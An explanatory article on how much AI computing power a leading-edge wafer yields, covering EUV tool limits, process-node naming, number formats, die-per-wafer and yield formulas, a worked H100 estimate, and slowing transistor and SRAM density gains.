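# How much AI computing power a leading-edge wafer yields, and how fast that grows

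## Wafers, process nodes and the limit set by lithography tools

Compute per wafer is the combined computing power of all the working AI accelerators (processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks) that a manufacturer gets from one wafer. A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 mm across for advanced chips. The number of advanced wafers the world can process in a year depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, supplies these machines, and it cannot build them as fast as its customers want. Total computing power can still grow faster than wafer output if denser transistors, less energy per operation and better chip designs increase the compute per wafer.

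A leading-edge wafer is made with one of the newest manufacturing processes. In 2026 these are the 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm families of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and the competing processes at Samsung and Intel. TSMC has about 90% of this production, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. AI companies pay for the newest processes because the alternatives cost more overall. *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, estimated that delivering the same AI application costs tens to thousands of times more on older AI chips or general-purpose chips.

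### From blank wafer to server

Designing a chip like the H100, Nvidia's most advanced accelerator in 2024, takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The finished design is a set of files describing the position of every feature. Specialists use those files to make photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip, much like a stencil.

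The factory, or fab, then builds the chip upwards from the bare silicon. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography tool projects the mask's pattern onto the resist. Developing the resist opens gaps in it, etching removes the film under the gaps, and a wash removes the remaining resist. The fab repeats this cycle until the transistors are complete, then many more times to build the metal wiring above them. The whole sequence takes hundreds of steps.

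All of this happens to the entire wafer at once. A coating or etching step takes about the same machine time whether the wafer holds a few dozen large chips or several hundred small ones, so the industry measures capacity in wafers.

The finished wafer is cut into rectangular dies, and those that fail testing are discarded. The fraction that works is the yield. A working die cannot run an AI model by itself, because it needs fast access to far more memory than fits on it. That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of ordinary DRAM dies stacked vertically and connected through the silicon. TSMC uses a packaging process called CoWoS to mount the processor die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a base layer with dense wiring between them. An H100 package has one processor die and six HBM stacks, though most versions ship with only five switched on. The package is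 mounted on a circuit board, which goes into a server in a data-centre rack. Epoch AI estimates that the processor die is made about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before, so the chips sold in one year come partly from the previous year's wafers.

### What a process node is

A process node is a named generation of manufacturing technology. Designers lay out a chip for one particular node and cannot simply move it to another. TSMC's recent nodes are N7, N5, N3 and N2, with A16 and A14 to follow. The N-numbers do not match the size of anything on the chip, although people usually read them as nanometres.

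Node numbers originally referred to two dimensions that were about equal until the mid-1990s, according to the journalist Samuel Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*. These were the gate length, which is the gap that current crosses inside a transistor, and the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Each generation shrank both by about 30%, which roughly halved a transistor's area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and doubled the number that fitted on the same silicon. Then chipmakers began to shrink gates faster than wires, and the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Later, gates nearly stopped shrinking while the node numbers kept falling. Intel's 22 nm process of 2011 had 26 nm gates and a 40 nm half-pitch, and so-called 7 nm transistors have 15 nm gates, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*. Paolo Gargini,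 who leads the industry's technology roadmap, told Moore that by 2011 the node number had "absolutely no meaning". Philip Wong of TSMC compared node names to car models in a talk reported by DVHardware.

Taken literally, node names greatly overstate gains in transistor density. Read as lengths, 7 and 2 imply that a 2 nm chip fits (7/2)², or about 12 times, as many transistors into the same area as a 7 nm chip. Moore describes a better guide, which multiplies the contacted gate pitch (the smallest distance from one transistor's gate to the next) by the metal pitch (the smallest distance between wires) to approximate the least area a transistor can occupy. At 7 nm these pitches are about 60 and 40 nm. For the 2 nm generation, the roadmap's 2021 edition projected 45 and 20 nm. The minimum area therefore falls from 2,400 to 900 square nanometres, a density gain of 2.7 times. Chipmakers also increase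 density by rearranging circuits, which this product misses, but even with those gains the total is far below 12 times.

A process's name can change even when the technology barely does. In *Nanometer Nonsense*, Gwennap complained that both leading foundries had let customers advertise 5 nm technology as a 4 nm process. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations of AI chips use TSMC processes called 4N and 4NP, which belong to the 5 nm family.

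### The exposure field and the largest possible die

An EUV tool scans a wafer one rectangle at a time, dozens of times per wafer. Each rectangle, called the exposure field, measures 26 by 33 mm, and its area of 858 mm² is the practical limit on die size. A larger die would need two exposures, with wires that line up at the seam to within a few nanometres. Many large GPUs and accelerators are already close to the largest die that is economical to make, according to TechSpot.

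High-NA tools, the next type of EUV tool, use wider-angle optics to print finer features, but they have a smaller field. To make those optics work with standard six-inch masks, ASML and the lens maker Zeiss doubled the magnification in one direction, which cuts the field to 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm², according to van Gerven's *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (2024). A full-size AI die would have to be stitched together from two exposures. ASML plans twelve-inch masks to restore the full field. Intel has begun volume production with High-NA on certain layers of a laptop processor, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

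Designers get around the limit on die size by putting several dies in one package. Nvidia's B200 contains two processor dies, and its planned Rubin Ultra has four. This makes performance per packaged chip a poor measure of progress in computing power per wafer. If a two-die package is twice as fast as the one-die package before it, and die size and yield are unchanged, a wafer still provides the same total computing power.

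### Why EUV tools are scarce

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the previous generation of tools, so it can draw much finer lines in a single exposure. According to Malik's *The Future Of EUV*, all nodes below 7 nm in the leading foundries' line-ups rely on it. In the 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts about 70 lithography layers on a 3 nm wafer, of which about 20 need EUV. Older, cheaper tools print the rest.

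Patel assumes that an EUV tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 whole-wafer exposures a year. With one exposure for each of those 20 layers, a tool can support roughly 30,000 finished 3 nm wafers a year. The wafer ceiling is the maximum number of leading-edge wafers that all installed tools can process in a year. It is lower than 30,000 times the number of tools, because makers of DRAM, including the DRAM in HBM, also need EUV tools. Patel's much-quoted figure of 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030 is based on the same kind of arithmetic.

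Building more tools is slow because they are complex and need parts from many specialized suppliers. Lasers strike falling droplets of tin three times to make them emit EUV light, which extremely precise mirrors carry to the wafer. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, accelerating at about nine times the force of gravity, and each layer has to align with the one below to within about 3 nm. The light source comes from San Diego, the mask stage from Connecticut and the optics mainly from Zeiss in Germany, where Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people do this work. More than ten thousand suppliers contribute to the supply chain. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer and reassembles them, which takes many months.

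Caution adds to the delay. Chip equipment makers have been through repeated booms and busts, and Patel says each firm in the supply chain plans for somewhat less demand than its customer forecasts. These reductions add up, so a mirror maker plans for much less demand than AI companies expect.

That caution has begun to ease. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV tools at around 65 for the year. It planned to raise this by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% increase in 2028, to about 110. A few months earlier, Patel had expected output to reach 100 only by 2030, so his forecast already looks too low. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML expected to fall short of demand in both years even with these increases, and that some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

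Still, new tools join an existing fleet that Patel puts at 250 to 300 machines, so 65 more enlarge it by roughly a quarter. ASML is also selling a growing number of upgrades that speed up installed tools.

### FLOP/s and number formats

The usual measure of an AI chip's computing power is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have fractional parts. Most of the operations in a neural network are part of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers.

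To multiply the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), a chip combines each row of the first with each column of the second. The first row and first column give the top-left entry, 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the other entries are 22, 43 and 50. Each entry takes two multiplications and two additions, because the chip adds each product to a running total, so the four entries take 16 operations. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations, or about 137 billion when n is 4,096. Nvidia's A100, which has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, would need at least 0.44 milliseconds to do that many.

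The phrase "with 16-bit numbers" matters because a chip's speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number: 16 in FP16 and BF16, 8 in FP8, and 4 in FP4. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller and move less data, so the same silicon can do more operations per second, but with less precision. The common version of FP4 has only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6). If the chip rounds the 5 down to 4 and the 7 down to 6, the top-left entry above comes out as 16 instead of 19. Real systems reduce this error by giving each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, and many models work acceptably despite the error that remains.

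According to Patel, Nvidia has optimised successive chips for lower-precision formats, moving from FP16 and BF16 in the A100 to FP8 in Hopper and mostly FP4 and FP6 in the new Rubin generation. There are therefore two valid ways to measure growth in FLOP/s. Fixed-format growth compares chips in the same format. Best-format growth compares each chip in the lowest-precision format it was designed for, and is higher whenever the newer chip's format has fewer bits. Both should use the dense peak, the highest rate a chip can reach without skipping zeros, because manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high that assumes half the numbers in a matrix are zero.

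### Three factors that multiply

With these definitions, the AI computing power that the industry produces in a year is a product of three terms:

**compute produced in a year = leading-edge wafers × share used for AI × compute per wafer**

The equation is true by definition, but its terms are hard to estimate. For the chips made in 2025, Epoch AI estimates a supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers, of which the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12%, or around 400,000. The same four used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, and Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year. The 2025 data therefore don't directly test Patel's forecast that the EUV limit will become the tightest constraint in the later 2020s.

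Because the terms multiply, so do their yearly growth factors. If wafer output grew by 10% a year, AI's share of it by 20% and compute per wafer by 30%, the amount of AI compute produced each year would grow by a factor of 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.716. That is about 72% a year, more than the 60% given by adding the percentages. After four years, annual production would be 8.7 times as large, compared with 3.0 times if compute per wafer had stayed constant.

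Forecasters of AI progress care about this split because much of the past growth in compute came from buying more chips. In an Epoch AI analysis cited by Grunewald and Phenicie, larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in the compute used to train AI models, better chips for about 27%, and longer training runs for the remaining third. More chips require more wafers or a larger share of them. If lithography limits wafer output, AI's share can keep rising, but from 12% it can grow at most about eightfold, even if phones and PCs get no wafers. A share that doubled every year would reach that limit in just over three years. After that, yearly production of AI computing power could grow faster than EUV capacity only if each wafer yielded more compute.

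## Calculating the compute on one wafer

The compute per wafer of any accelerator is the product of four numbers:

**compute per wafer = whole dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield × peak FLOP/s per die**

The dimensions of the wafer and die largely determine how many dies fit on a wafer, and chip designers publish each chip's peak performance. Manufacturers keep both yields secret, and die yield causes most of the uncertainty in the estimate. One wafer of Nvidia H100s provides about 35 petaFLOP/s (35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) with 16-bit numbers, and a reasonable range is 28 to 50.

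### Choosing the measure

One chip has several peaks, so an estimate has to begin with a choice among them. The product page from Nvidia lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8 for the H100 SXM, the version for the company's own server boards. An asterisk marks both figures. The footnote in an H100 datasheet from Nvidia (2024) explains that such figures are half as high without sparsity. The dense peaks are therefore:

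| Number format | Dense peak (teraFLOP/s) | Peak with sparsity (teraFLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TF32 (32-bit numbers cut to 19 bits) | 495 | 989 |
| BF16 or FP16 | 989 | 1,979 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 3,958 |

Two of the numbers appear twice, so a figure of 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the H100 may refer to 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity or 8-bit arithmetic without it.

Fixed-format growth measures how much more arithmetic of the same kind a newer wafer can do. 16-bit is the natural format for a long series because Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported it since before 2017. But a 16-bit series misses a real gain when developers move to number formats with fewer bits.

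Best-format growth measures the arithmetic available to a developer who adopts each new format as soon as a chip supports it, which few developers do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reports in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that most developers still trained models in 16-bit formats that year and that 8-bit training was in early adoption. IFP knew of no flagship model trained in FP4. OpenAI's GPT-OSS did use 4-bit numbers, but it mixed them with longer ones, so the chips had to run the calculation on their 8-bit circuits. An Epoch AI chart that IFP reproduces shows that new formats took three to four years to spread in past cycles. If new formats such as FP4 follow that pattern, best-format growth will overstate the usable gain for several years after each one arrives.

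The choice of number format can change a conclusion by more than a factor of two. IFP estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether it scored Nvidia's Blackwell chips in FP8 or FP4.

A third option is to multiply FLOP/s by the number of bits. Epoch AI compares chips this way in its data on performance per dollar, and US export rules use a similar score called total processing performance. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both of its main formats (989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8). Halving the bits therefore no longer doubles the result automatically, but the score can still depend on the format. IFP lists Nvidia's GB300 at 5,000 teraFLOP/s in FP8 and 15,000 in FP4, which gives scores of 40,000 and 60,000. IFP also objects that the score treats operations in different formats as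 interchangeable, when for many workloads they are not.

This calculation uses the H100's dense peak, which applies to any matrix. The higher sparse peak applies only to models pruned so that two numbers in every group of four are zero. The dense peak also allows a fair comparison with chips from before 2020, which don't support sparsity. Counting sparsity would add a twofold jump in 2020, even if nobody used the feature.

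Throughput can be given as a peak or as what programs achieve. The peak is calculated from the chip's design figures. The H100 SXM has 132 active copies of a processing block that Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor, or SM. Each can do 4,096 dense 16-bit operations per clock cycle, and the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood lists the clock at 1.83 GHz for low-precision work. The peak is therefore 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion, or about 989 trillion operations per second. Real programs achieve less because the circuits spend time waiting for data. Well-tuned training runs often reach 35 to 50% of the peak.

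Peak throughput is the better starting point for calculating compute per wafer because it depends only on the chip. Achieved throughput is closer to what an AI company cares about, but it also depends on the model, the software and the network between chips, so two owners of identical chips would report different amounts of compute per wafer. A forecaster who needs to estimate useful work can multiply the peak by a utilisation rate.

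The dense 16-bit peak, then, is the safest main figure for measuring growth over many years, with the best-format figure beside it. Neither figure reflects memory. The H100 and the later H200 use the same processor die and have the same peak, so their compute per wafer is the same, although the H200's larger and faster memory makes it better at running many models.

### Counting whole dies

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². The outermost ring is unusable, and Epoch AI assumes a loss of 3 mm around the edge. That leaves a circle 294 mm across with an area of about 67,900 mm². Dividing by the H100's die area of 814 mm² gives 83, but no one can cut 83 whole rectangles of that size from a circle, because the rim cuts through many of them. A standard approximation subtracts those partial dies:

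**dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)**

Here d is the usable diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term is the usable area divided by the die area. The second is the circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, which approximates the number of dies that the rim cuts through. For the H100 the terms are 83.4 and 22.9, and the result is about 60 dies.

The wafer's rim reduces the die count much more for large dies than for small ones. It eliminates 27% of the theoretical count for the H100 and would eliminate about 10% for a 100 mm² die. Increasing the die area by a tenth therefore reduces the number of dies per wafer by more than a tenth.

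The approximation slightly undercounts dies of this size. Suppose the H100 die measures 26 by 31.3 mm, which would match its area and use the full width of the exposure field. A regular grid would then fit 62 to 67 whole dies, depending on whether the wafer's centre falls in the middle of a die, on an edge or at a corner. Nvidia does not publish the die's exact shape, so 60 is a reasonable working figure, though it may be up to a tenth too low. Using the same formula for every chip keeps most of this error out of growth rates.

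### Estimating die yield

The simplest yield model assumes that defects land on the wafer independently and at random, like raindrops on paving stones. If there are D defects per square centimetre and a die has an area of A square centimetres, the average die has A × D defects. The Poisson distribution then gives the fraction of dies with none:

**yield = e^(−AD)**

Foundries rarely publish current defect densities, so we use 0.1 defects per square centimetre as an illustration. At that density, a 1 cm² die would have a 90% yield. The H100 die, at 8.14 cm², would average 0.81 defects, so only 44% of dies, or 27 out of 60, would have none.

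Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch or a badly processed patch puts many of them on a few dies and leaves the others clean, so the same total number of defects ruins fewer dies. The negative binomial model allows for this with a clustering parameter, α:

**yield = (1 + AD ÷ α)^(−α)**

A smaller α means tighter clusters, and with a very large α the formula reduces to the Poisson one. With α = 2 and the same defect density, the share of H100 dies that are perfect rises from 44% to 51%, or 30 dies per wafer. For the 1 cm² die, the two models differ by less than half a percentage point. The choice of model therefore matters much more for AI accelerators than for phone chips.

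Both formulas assume that any defect ruins a die. This is too strict for accelerators, because they consist largely of repeated blocks and the designer can include spares. According to Nvidia (2022), the complete H100 die has 144 SMs, 60 MB of cache (fast memory on the die) and 12 memory controllers. The H100 SXM uses 132 SMs, 50 MB of cache and 10 controllers. HWCooling's *Nvidia Hopper GPU architecture revealed* explains that few dies this large are free of defects, so Nvidia planned from the start to disable part of the chip.

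The benefit can be estimated roughly if we assume that SMs cover 60% of the die, that the spares can absorb every defect there, and that a defect anywhere else is fatal. Under the Poisson model with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the saleable share then rises from 44% to 72%, or from 27 dies to 43. Each die has 132 working SMs instead of 144, but the wafer provides about 5,700 instead of 3,800. The 60% share is a guess, and spare cache and memory controllers would improve the result.

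Because of these spares, the yield in the calculation should be the fraction of dies good enough to sell, and the peak performance should be that of the product sold. Nvidia switches off 12 of the 144 SMs even in a perfect die before selling it as an H100 SXM, so counting all 144 would overstate the peak by 9%.

Dies from one wafer can also go into different products. The H100 PCIe, a version for standard servers, has 114 active SMs and a dense 16-bit peak of about 756 teraFLOP/s, according to an Nvidia datasheet. If a fifth of the dies went into that version, the wafer's total would be about 5% lower than if they all went into H100 SXMs.

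Export rules have affected this mix more than defects have. To comply with them, Nvidia sold China the H20, which uses the same die with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled and reaches only 296 teraFLOP/s in FP8. IFP estimates that by the end of 2025 buyers had installed about 3.56 million H100s, H200s and similar chips, and 1.46 million H20s. The average across these chips is about 1,490 teraFLOP/s, a quarter below the H100's 1,979. An estimate of what the industry actually produced should use this average rather than the H100 figure, which is the right one for estimating what a wafer can provide.

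### Packaging losses and Epoch AI's conversion

A working die can still be lost when TSMC attaches it to the interposer beside its memory. If the finished package fails its tests, the manufacturer cannot recover the die or the HBM. Epoch AI includes this loss in the formula it uses to convert chip production into wafers:

**wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)**

A unit is one packaged chip, so when a package contains more than one die, "dies per wafer" has to mean complete sets of dies. Nvidia's B200 has two dies of about 800 mm² each. A wafer holds about 62 of these dies, so "dies per wafer" is 31. Epoch AI's method accounts for this by using both the die size and the number of dies per package.

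The formula applies the die yield only once, even for a two-die package, instead of squaring it. Manufacturers test dies before packaging, so they do not normally waste a good die by packaging it with a faulty one. The packaging yield covers later losses.

Epoch AI puts die yield on advanced nodes at 50 to 85%, with larger dies at the lower end. It assumes a packaging yield of 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S, the mature version of the process, which TSMC uses for the H100. Blackwell chips need CoWoS-L, a newer version that connects the dies through small silicon bridges. In its cost model for the B200, Epoch AI uses a die yield of 40 to 70%, most likely 60%, and a packaging yield of 65 to 95%.

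Packaging failures are expensive because they destroy nearly finished products. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, these failures add about $1,000 to the cost of each good B200, slightly more than the $900 its two processor dies cost.

These cost figures also provide a check on the die count. At Epoch AI's price of $17,000 per wafer and a die yield of 60%, a cost of $450 per good die implies about 63 dies per wafer, close to the 62 that the approximation gives for an 800 mm² die. This agreement does not confirm the yield, because the cost per good die and the check both assume 60%.

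No chip designer or foundry discloses these inputs. Epoch AI estimates them from public specifications and analysts' reports, then runs its model 10,000 times, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. It has "a fair amount of confidence" in its annual totals, which agree with several outside estimates. But those comparisons mostly concern packaging and memory, so they provide little evidence about die yield.

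### The H100 worked through

Nvidia's H100 white paper confirms the die area of 814 mm². Nvidia published it before finalizing the specifications, and it lists dense 16-bit performance as 1,000 teraFLOP/s for the SXM version and 800 for the PCIe version. The final figures are 989 and 756, so the early numbers are too high by 1% and 6%. They still appear in copies of old datasheets.

The low and high cases below use the ends of Epoch AI's general ranges. The central case uses the 60% die yield from Epoch AI's B200 model, because the B200's dies are almost the same size and are made on a closely related process.

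| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole dies per wafer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Die yield | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| Packaging yield | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Working H100s per wafer | 28.5 | 34.9 | 50.5 |
| Dense 16-bit petaFLOP/s per wafer | 28 | 35 | 50 |
| Dense 8-bit petaFLOP/s per wafer | 56 | 69 | 100 |

In the central case, a wafer yields 60 × 0.60 × 0.97 = 34.9 working chips, which provide about 35 petaFLOP/s at 0.989 petaFLOP/s each. The high case is optimistic for a die this close to the maximum size, though the spare SMs make it possible. Early in production, the yield could have been below the low case. At 40%, the bottom of the B200 range, a wafer would provide about 23 petaFLOP/s.

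Die yield changes the result by a factor of 1.7 between the low and high cases, compared with 1.04 for packaging. If 67 dies fit on the wafer instead of 60, every result rises by 12%. Better evidence on die yield would therefore narrow the range more than a more precise count of dies per wafer.

The same figures can be used to estimate how many wafers a known number of chips required. IFP reports that in June 2025 the Colossus fleet at Elon Musk's company xAI included 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. Those 200,000 chips needed about 5,700 wafers in the central case, and between 4,000 and 7,000 across the range. Epoch AI estimates that the world's foundries produced about 1.7 million 5 nm-class wafers in 2024, so one of the largest AI fleets of its time used the equivalent of about 0.3% of a year's output.

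Growth rates are more reliable than these absolute figures. When two chips have similar die sizes and come from equally mature processes, their unknown yields are roughly the same and cancel out of the ratio of their compute per wafer.

### Common errors and how to spot them

The easiest mistake is probably to compare whole packages, because designers publish specifications per package. In IFP's figures for eight-chip servers, the B200 delivers 4,500 teraFLOP/s in dense FP8, 2.3 times the H100's 1,979. But the B200 has two dies to the H100's one, and per square millimetre of die it delivers 2.8 teraFLOP/s to the H100's 2.4, a gain of only 16%. When a package's transistor count or silicon area has doubled, a large jump in its performance may come mostly from the added silicon.

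Mixing sparse and dense figures produces an error of a factor of exactly two, and headline figures for whole systems are a frequent cause. In the same white paper, Nvidia lists 16 petaFLOP/s for a server containing eight H100s, using FP16 with sparsity, and over 32 petaFLOP/s for an eight-chip board, using FP8 with sparsity. In dense FP16, the same eight chips reach about 8 petaFLOP/s. Readers can tell which kind of figure a headline uses by dividing it by the number of chips and comparing the result with the table of peaks above.

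Mixing number formats also tends to introduce a factor of two, so the size of a discrepancy does not always identify its cause. From the A100 to its successor, the H100, the dense 16-bit peak rose 3.2 times, from 312 to 989 teraFLOP/s. Comparing the H100 in FP8 with the A100 in FP16 gives a gain of 6.3 times, which is legitimate if the author labels it as a best-format figure. Comparing the H100's sparse 16-bit peak with the A100's dense one also gives 6.3, but that comparison is wrong. Readers can tell these cases apart only from the footnotes. An estimate that omits the number format, or does not say whether its peaks are dense, is not usable until someone has traced it to the datasheets.

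Ignoring low yields early in production is harder to detect, because the chip's specifications don't change as yields improve. At the low end of Epoch AI's B200 ranges, 40% of dies work and 65% of packages survive, so 26% of the original dies reach a customer. At the high end, 67% do. The same design on the same process could provide 2.6 times as much compute per wafer at the high end as at the low end. The ranges express Epoch AI's uncertainty, not a change measured between two dates, but Blackwell's packaging yields did start low and later improve.

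An estimate that assumes mature yields from the start of production places all of a new chip's gain in compute per wafer in its launch year. It also overstates how many chips the designer could have produced from the wafers it bought, an error that a comparison with estimated sales can reveal. Estimates of annual production should use the yield at the time the factory processed the wafers. Measures of technological progress should instead compare chips at the same stage of maturity, because low yields on a new process can make a better design look worse.

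## Separating the gain from denser transistors

One way to get more compute from a wafer is to fit more transistors into each square millimetre. Nvidia raised the transistor density of its AI accelerators about eightfold between the V100 of 2017 and the Rubin chips of 2026, or 26% a year. Density grew faster before 2020 than after. TSMC's recent processes have added less density than earlier ones, partly because on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking.

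Engineers build logic, the circuits that calculate, from standard cells. Each cell is a small ready-made circuit that does one simple job, such as combining two bits. Its width depends on the gate pitch, and its height on the metal pitch and on how many wires run across it. To shrink cells at a new node, the fab can print gates and wires closer together, or designers can rearrange the cell so that it needs fewer of them.

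Suppose a fab cuts both pitches by 10% and designers reduce the cell's height from six wires to five. The cell's area falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.675 of its old value, which makes the logic 1.48 times as dense. The smaller pitches alone would have made it 1.23 times as dense.

Static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory on the die, benefits less from rearrangement. A typical SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors, and chipmakers already pack these cells very tightly. The cell must keep its bit despite random differences between its transistors, which matter more as transistors shrink. According to *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), the cell also wastes space because it has four transistors of one electrical type and two of the other, an imbalance that requires special layout rules.

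Input-output circuits shrink least because they have to drive signals through wires outside the die and line up with the metal bumps that connect the die to its package. In a test package that Ahmad and colleagues describe, TSMC rearranged these bumps and reduced their spacing from 45 to 38.8 micrometres, which made the strip of die needed for the link circuits 19% narrower. That saving came from better packaging, with little contribution from smaller transistors.

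### The density gain of a whole chip

Because the parts shrink at different rates, the gain for a whole chip depends on its mix:

**new area = sum of (each part's share of the old area ÷ that part's density gain)**

The chip's density gain is 1 divided by the new area. Take an accelerator that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% input-output and other analogue circuits. TSMC uses the same mix for its "chip density" figures, according to Shilov (2022), in *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*. Moving from N5 to N3E, the main 3 nm process, makes logic 1.6 times as dense. If nothing else shrinks, the calculation is:

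**0.5 ÷ 1.6 + 0.3 ÷ 1 + 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.8125**

The die shrinks to 0.8125 of its old area, so the chip becomes 1 ÷ 0.8125 = 1.23 times as dense. TSMC's figure for this step is about 1.3, so the other circuits probably shrink a little too. Even if the logic took up no space, density would only double, because half of the old die would remain. Logic now covers 38% of the smaller die, down from 50%, so the next improvement in logic density will have less effect.

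Designers of large AI chips usually keep the die near the maximum size and use denser transistors to fit more circuits on it. If they expand every part in proportion, the die holds 1.23 times as much logic. If they leave the memory and input-output circuits unchanged, the logic area holds 1.6 times as much, but the arithmetic circuits may spend more time waiting for data. For the gain in arithmetic per wafer from a new node, 1.23 is therefore a cautious estimate and 1.6 is an optimistic one.

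### TSMC's claims for each node

TSMC has announced some density gains for logic alone and others for a chip that mixes logic with other circuits, so its figures are not always comparable. For N5, TSMC (2019) claimed 1.8 times the logic density of N7. For N2, TSMC's research vice president, Geoffrey Yeap, claimed a gain of more than 1.15 times in chip density, as quoted in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025).

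The logic figure for N3E comes from AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Five 3nm Process Technologies, Adds FinFlex For Design Flexibility*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists the later nodes, with logic and mixed-chip gains in separate rows.

| Step | Logic alone | Mixed chip | Volume production of the newer node | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N7 to N5 | 1.8× | not given | 2020 | TSMC |
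| N5 to N3E | 1.6× | about 1.3× | 2023 | AnandTech; Shilov |
| N3E to N2 | not given | more than 1.15× | 2025 | LaPedus |
| N2P to A16 | not given | 1.07–1.10× | 2027 | Tom's Hardware |
| N2 to A14 | 1.23× | 1.2× | 2028 | Tom's Hardware |
| A14 to A13 | 1.06× | not given | 2029 | Tom's Hardware |

The gains in these rows can't all be multiplied together. A16 is N2P, an improved N2, with the power wiring moved to the back of the wafer. TSMC compares A14 with N2 rather than A16, so multiplying the A16 and A14 gains would overstate progress. A13 is a slightly shrunk version of A14 that, according to TSMC (2026), saves 6% in area.

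The missing mixed-chip figure for N5 can be estimated. SRAM cells shrank from 0.027 to 0.021 square micrometres between N7 and N5, a density gain of 1.29 times. With a logic gain of 1.8 times and no gain for analogue circuits, the formula gives a chip about 1.4 times as dense. The mixed-chip gains from N5, N3E and N2 were therefore roughly 1.4, 1.3 and 1.15 times. Gains clearly slowed, but much less than comparing N5's logic-only gain of 1.8 with N2's mixed-chip gain of 1.15 would suggest.

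These ratios are TSMC's own claims, and some have changed. In 2022, TSMC promised only "over 1.1" for N2. Its figures for N5 logic ranged from 1.7 to 1.84, according to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*. Reporters multiplied such ratios by known 7 nm densities to get absolute densities, such as 171 million transistors per mm², that Angstronomics considers wrong. The ratios are safer to use than these derived densities.

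### The halt in SRAM scaling

TSMC's 3 nm generation barely shrank SRAM cells. The high-density cell in N3E covers 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in N5, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022). The original N3 process had a 5% smaller cell, but few products used it.

WikiChip Fuse illustrates the effect with a hypothetical chip of 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. The chip would cover 255 mm² on TSMC's 16 nm process, with SRAM taking up 18% of the area. It would shrink to 56 mm² on N5 but only to about 44 mm² on N3, where SRAM would take up nearly 30% of the area.

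N2 increased SRAM density somewhat without shrinking the cell. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, published before N2's presentation, gave a cell size of about 0.0175 square micrometres, but a 2025 paper listed on TSMC's *Memory* page puts it at 0.021, the same as before. The improvement came from needing fewer circuits around the cells. Cells in a column share a wire called a bitline, which connects them to the circuits that read and write data. Each idle cell leaks a little current onto the bitline, which limits how many cells can share it. LaPedus explains that N2's new transistors leak less relative to the current they carry when on, so TSMC could raise the limit from 256 cells to 512. Longer columns need fewer read and write circuits for the same amount of memory.

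Memory at N2 holds 38.1 megabits per mm², 10% more than at the previous node. Lammers, writing in Semiconductor Digest, gives 32 for the N5 generation, so the total gain over two full nodes was 19%. Multiplying bits per mm² by cell area gives the share of a memory block that cells occupy, which rose from 67% at N5 to 80% at N2. If TSMC eliminated all the remaining overhead without shrinking the cells, density would rise by only another 25%.

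Faster types of SRAM have scaled no better. According to MediaTek data in the article by Ahmad and colleagues, logic area fell by 40% from N5 to N2, while the high-current six-transistor cell shrank by 2% and an eight-transistor cell by 18%. MediaTek responded with a ten-transistor cell that has a more balanced layout and stores 22 to 63% more bits per mm² than TSMC's eight-transistor cell. Redesign can still make some memories smaller, although this cell does not replace the densest six-transistor type.

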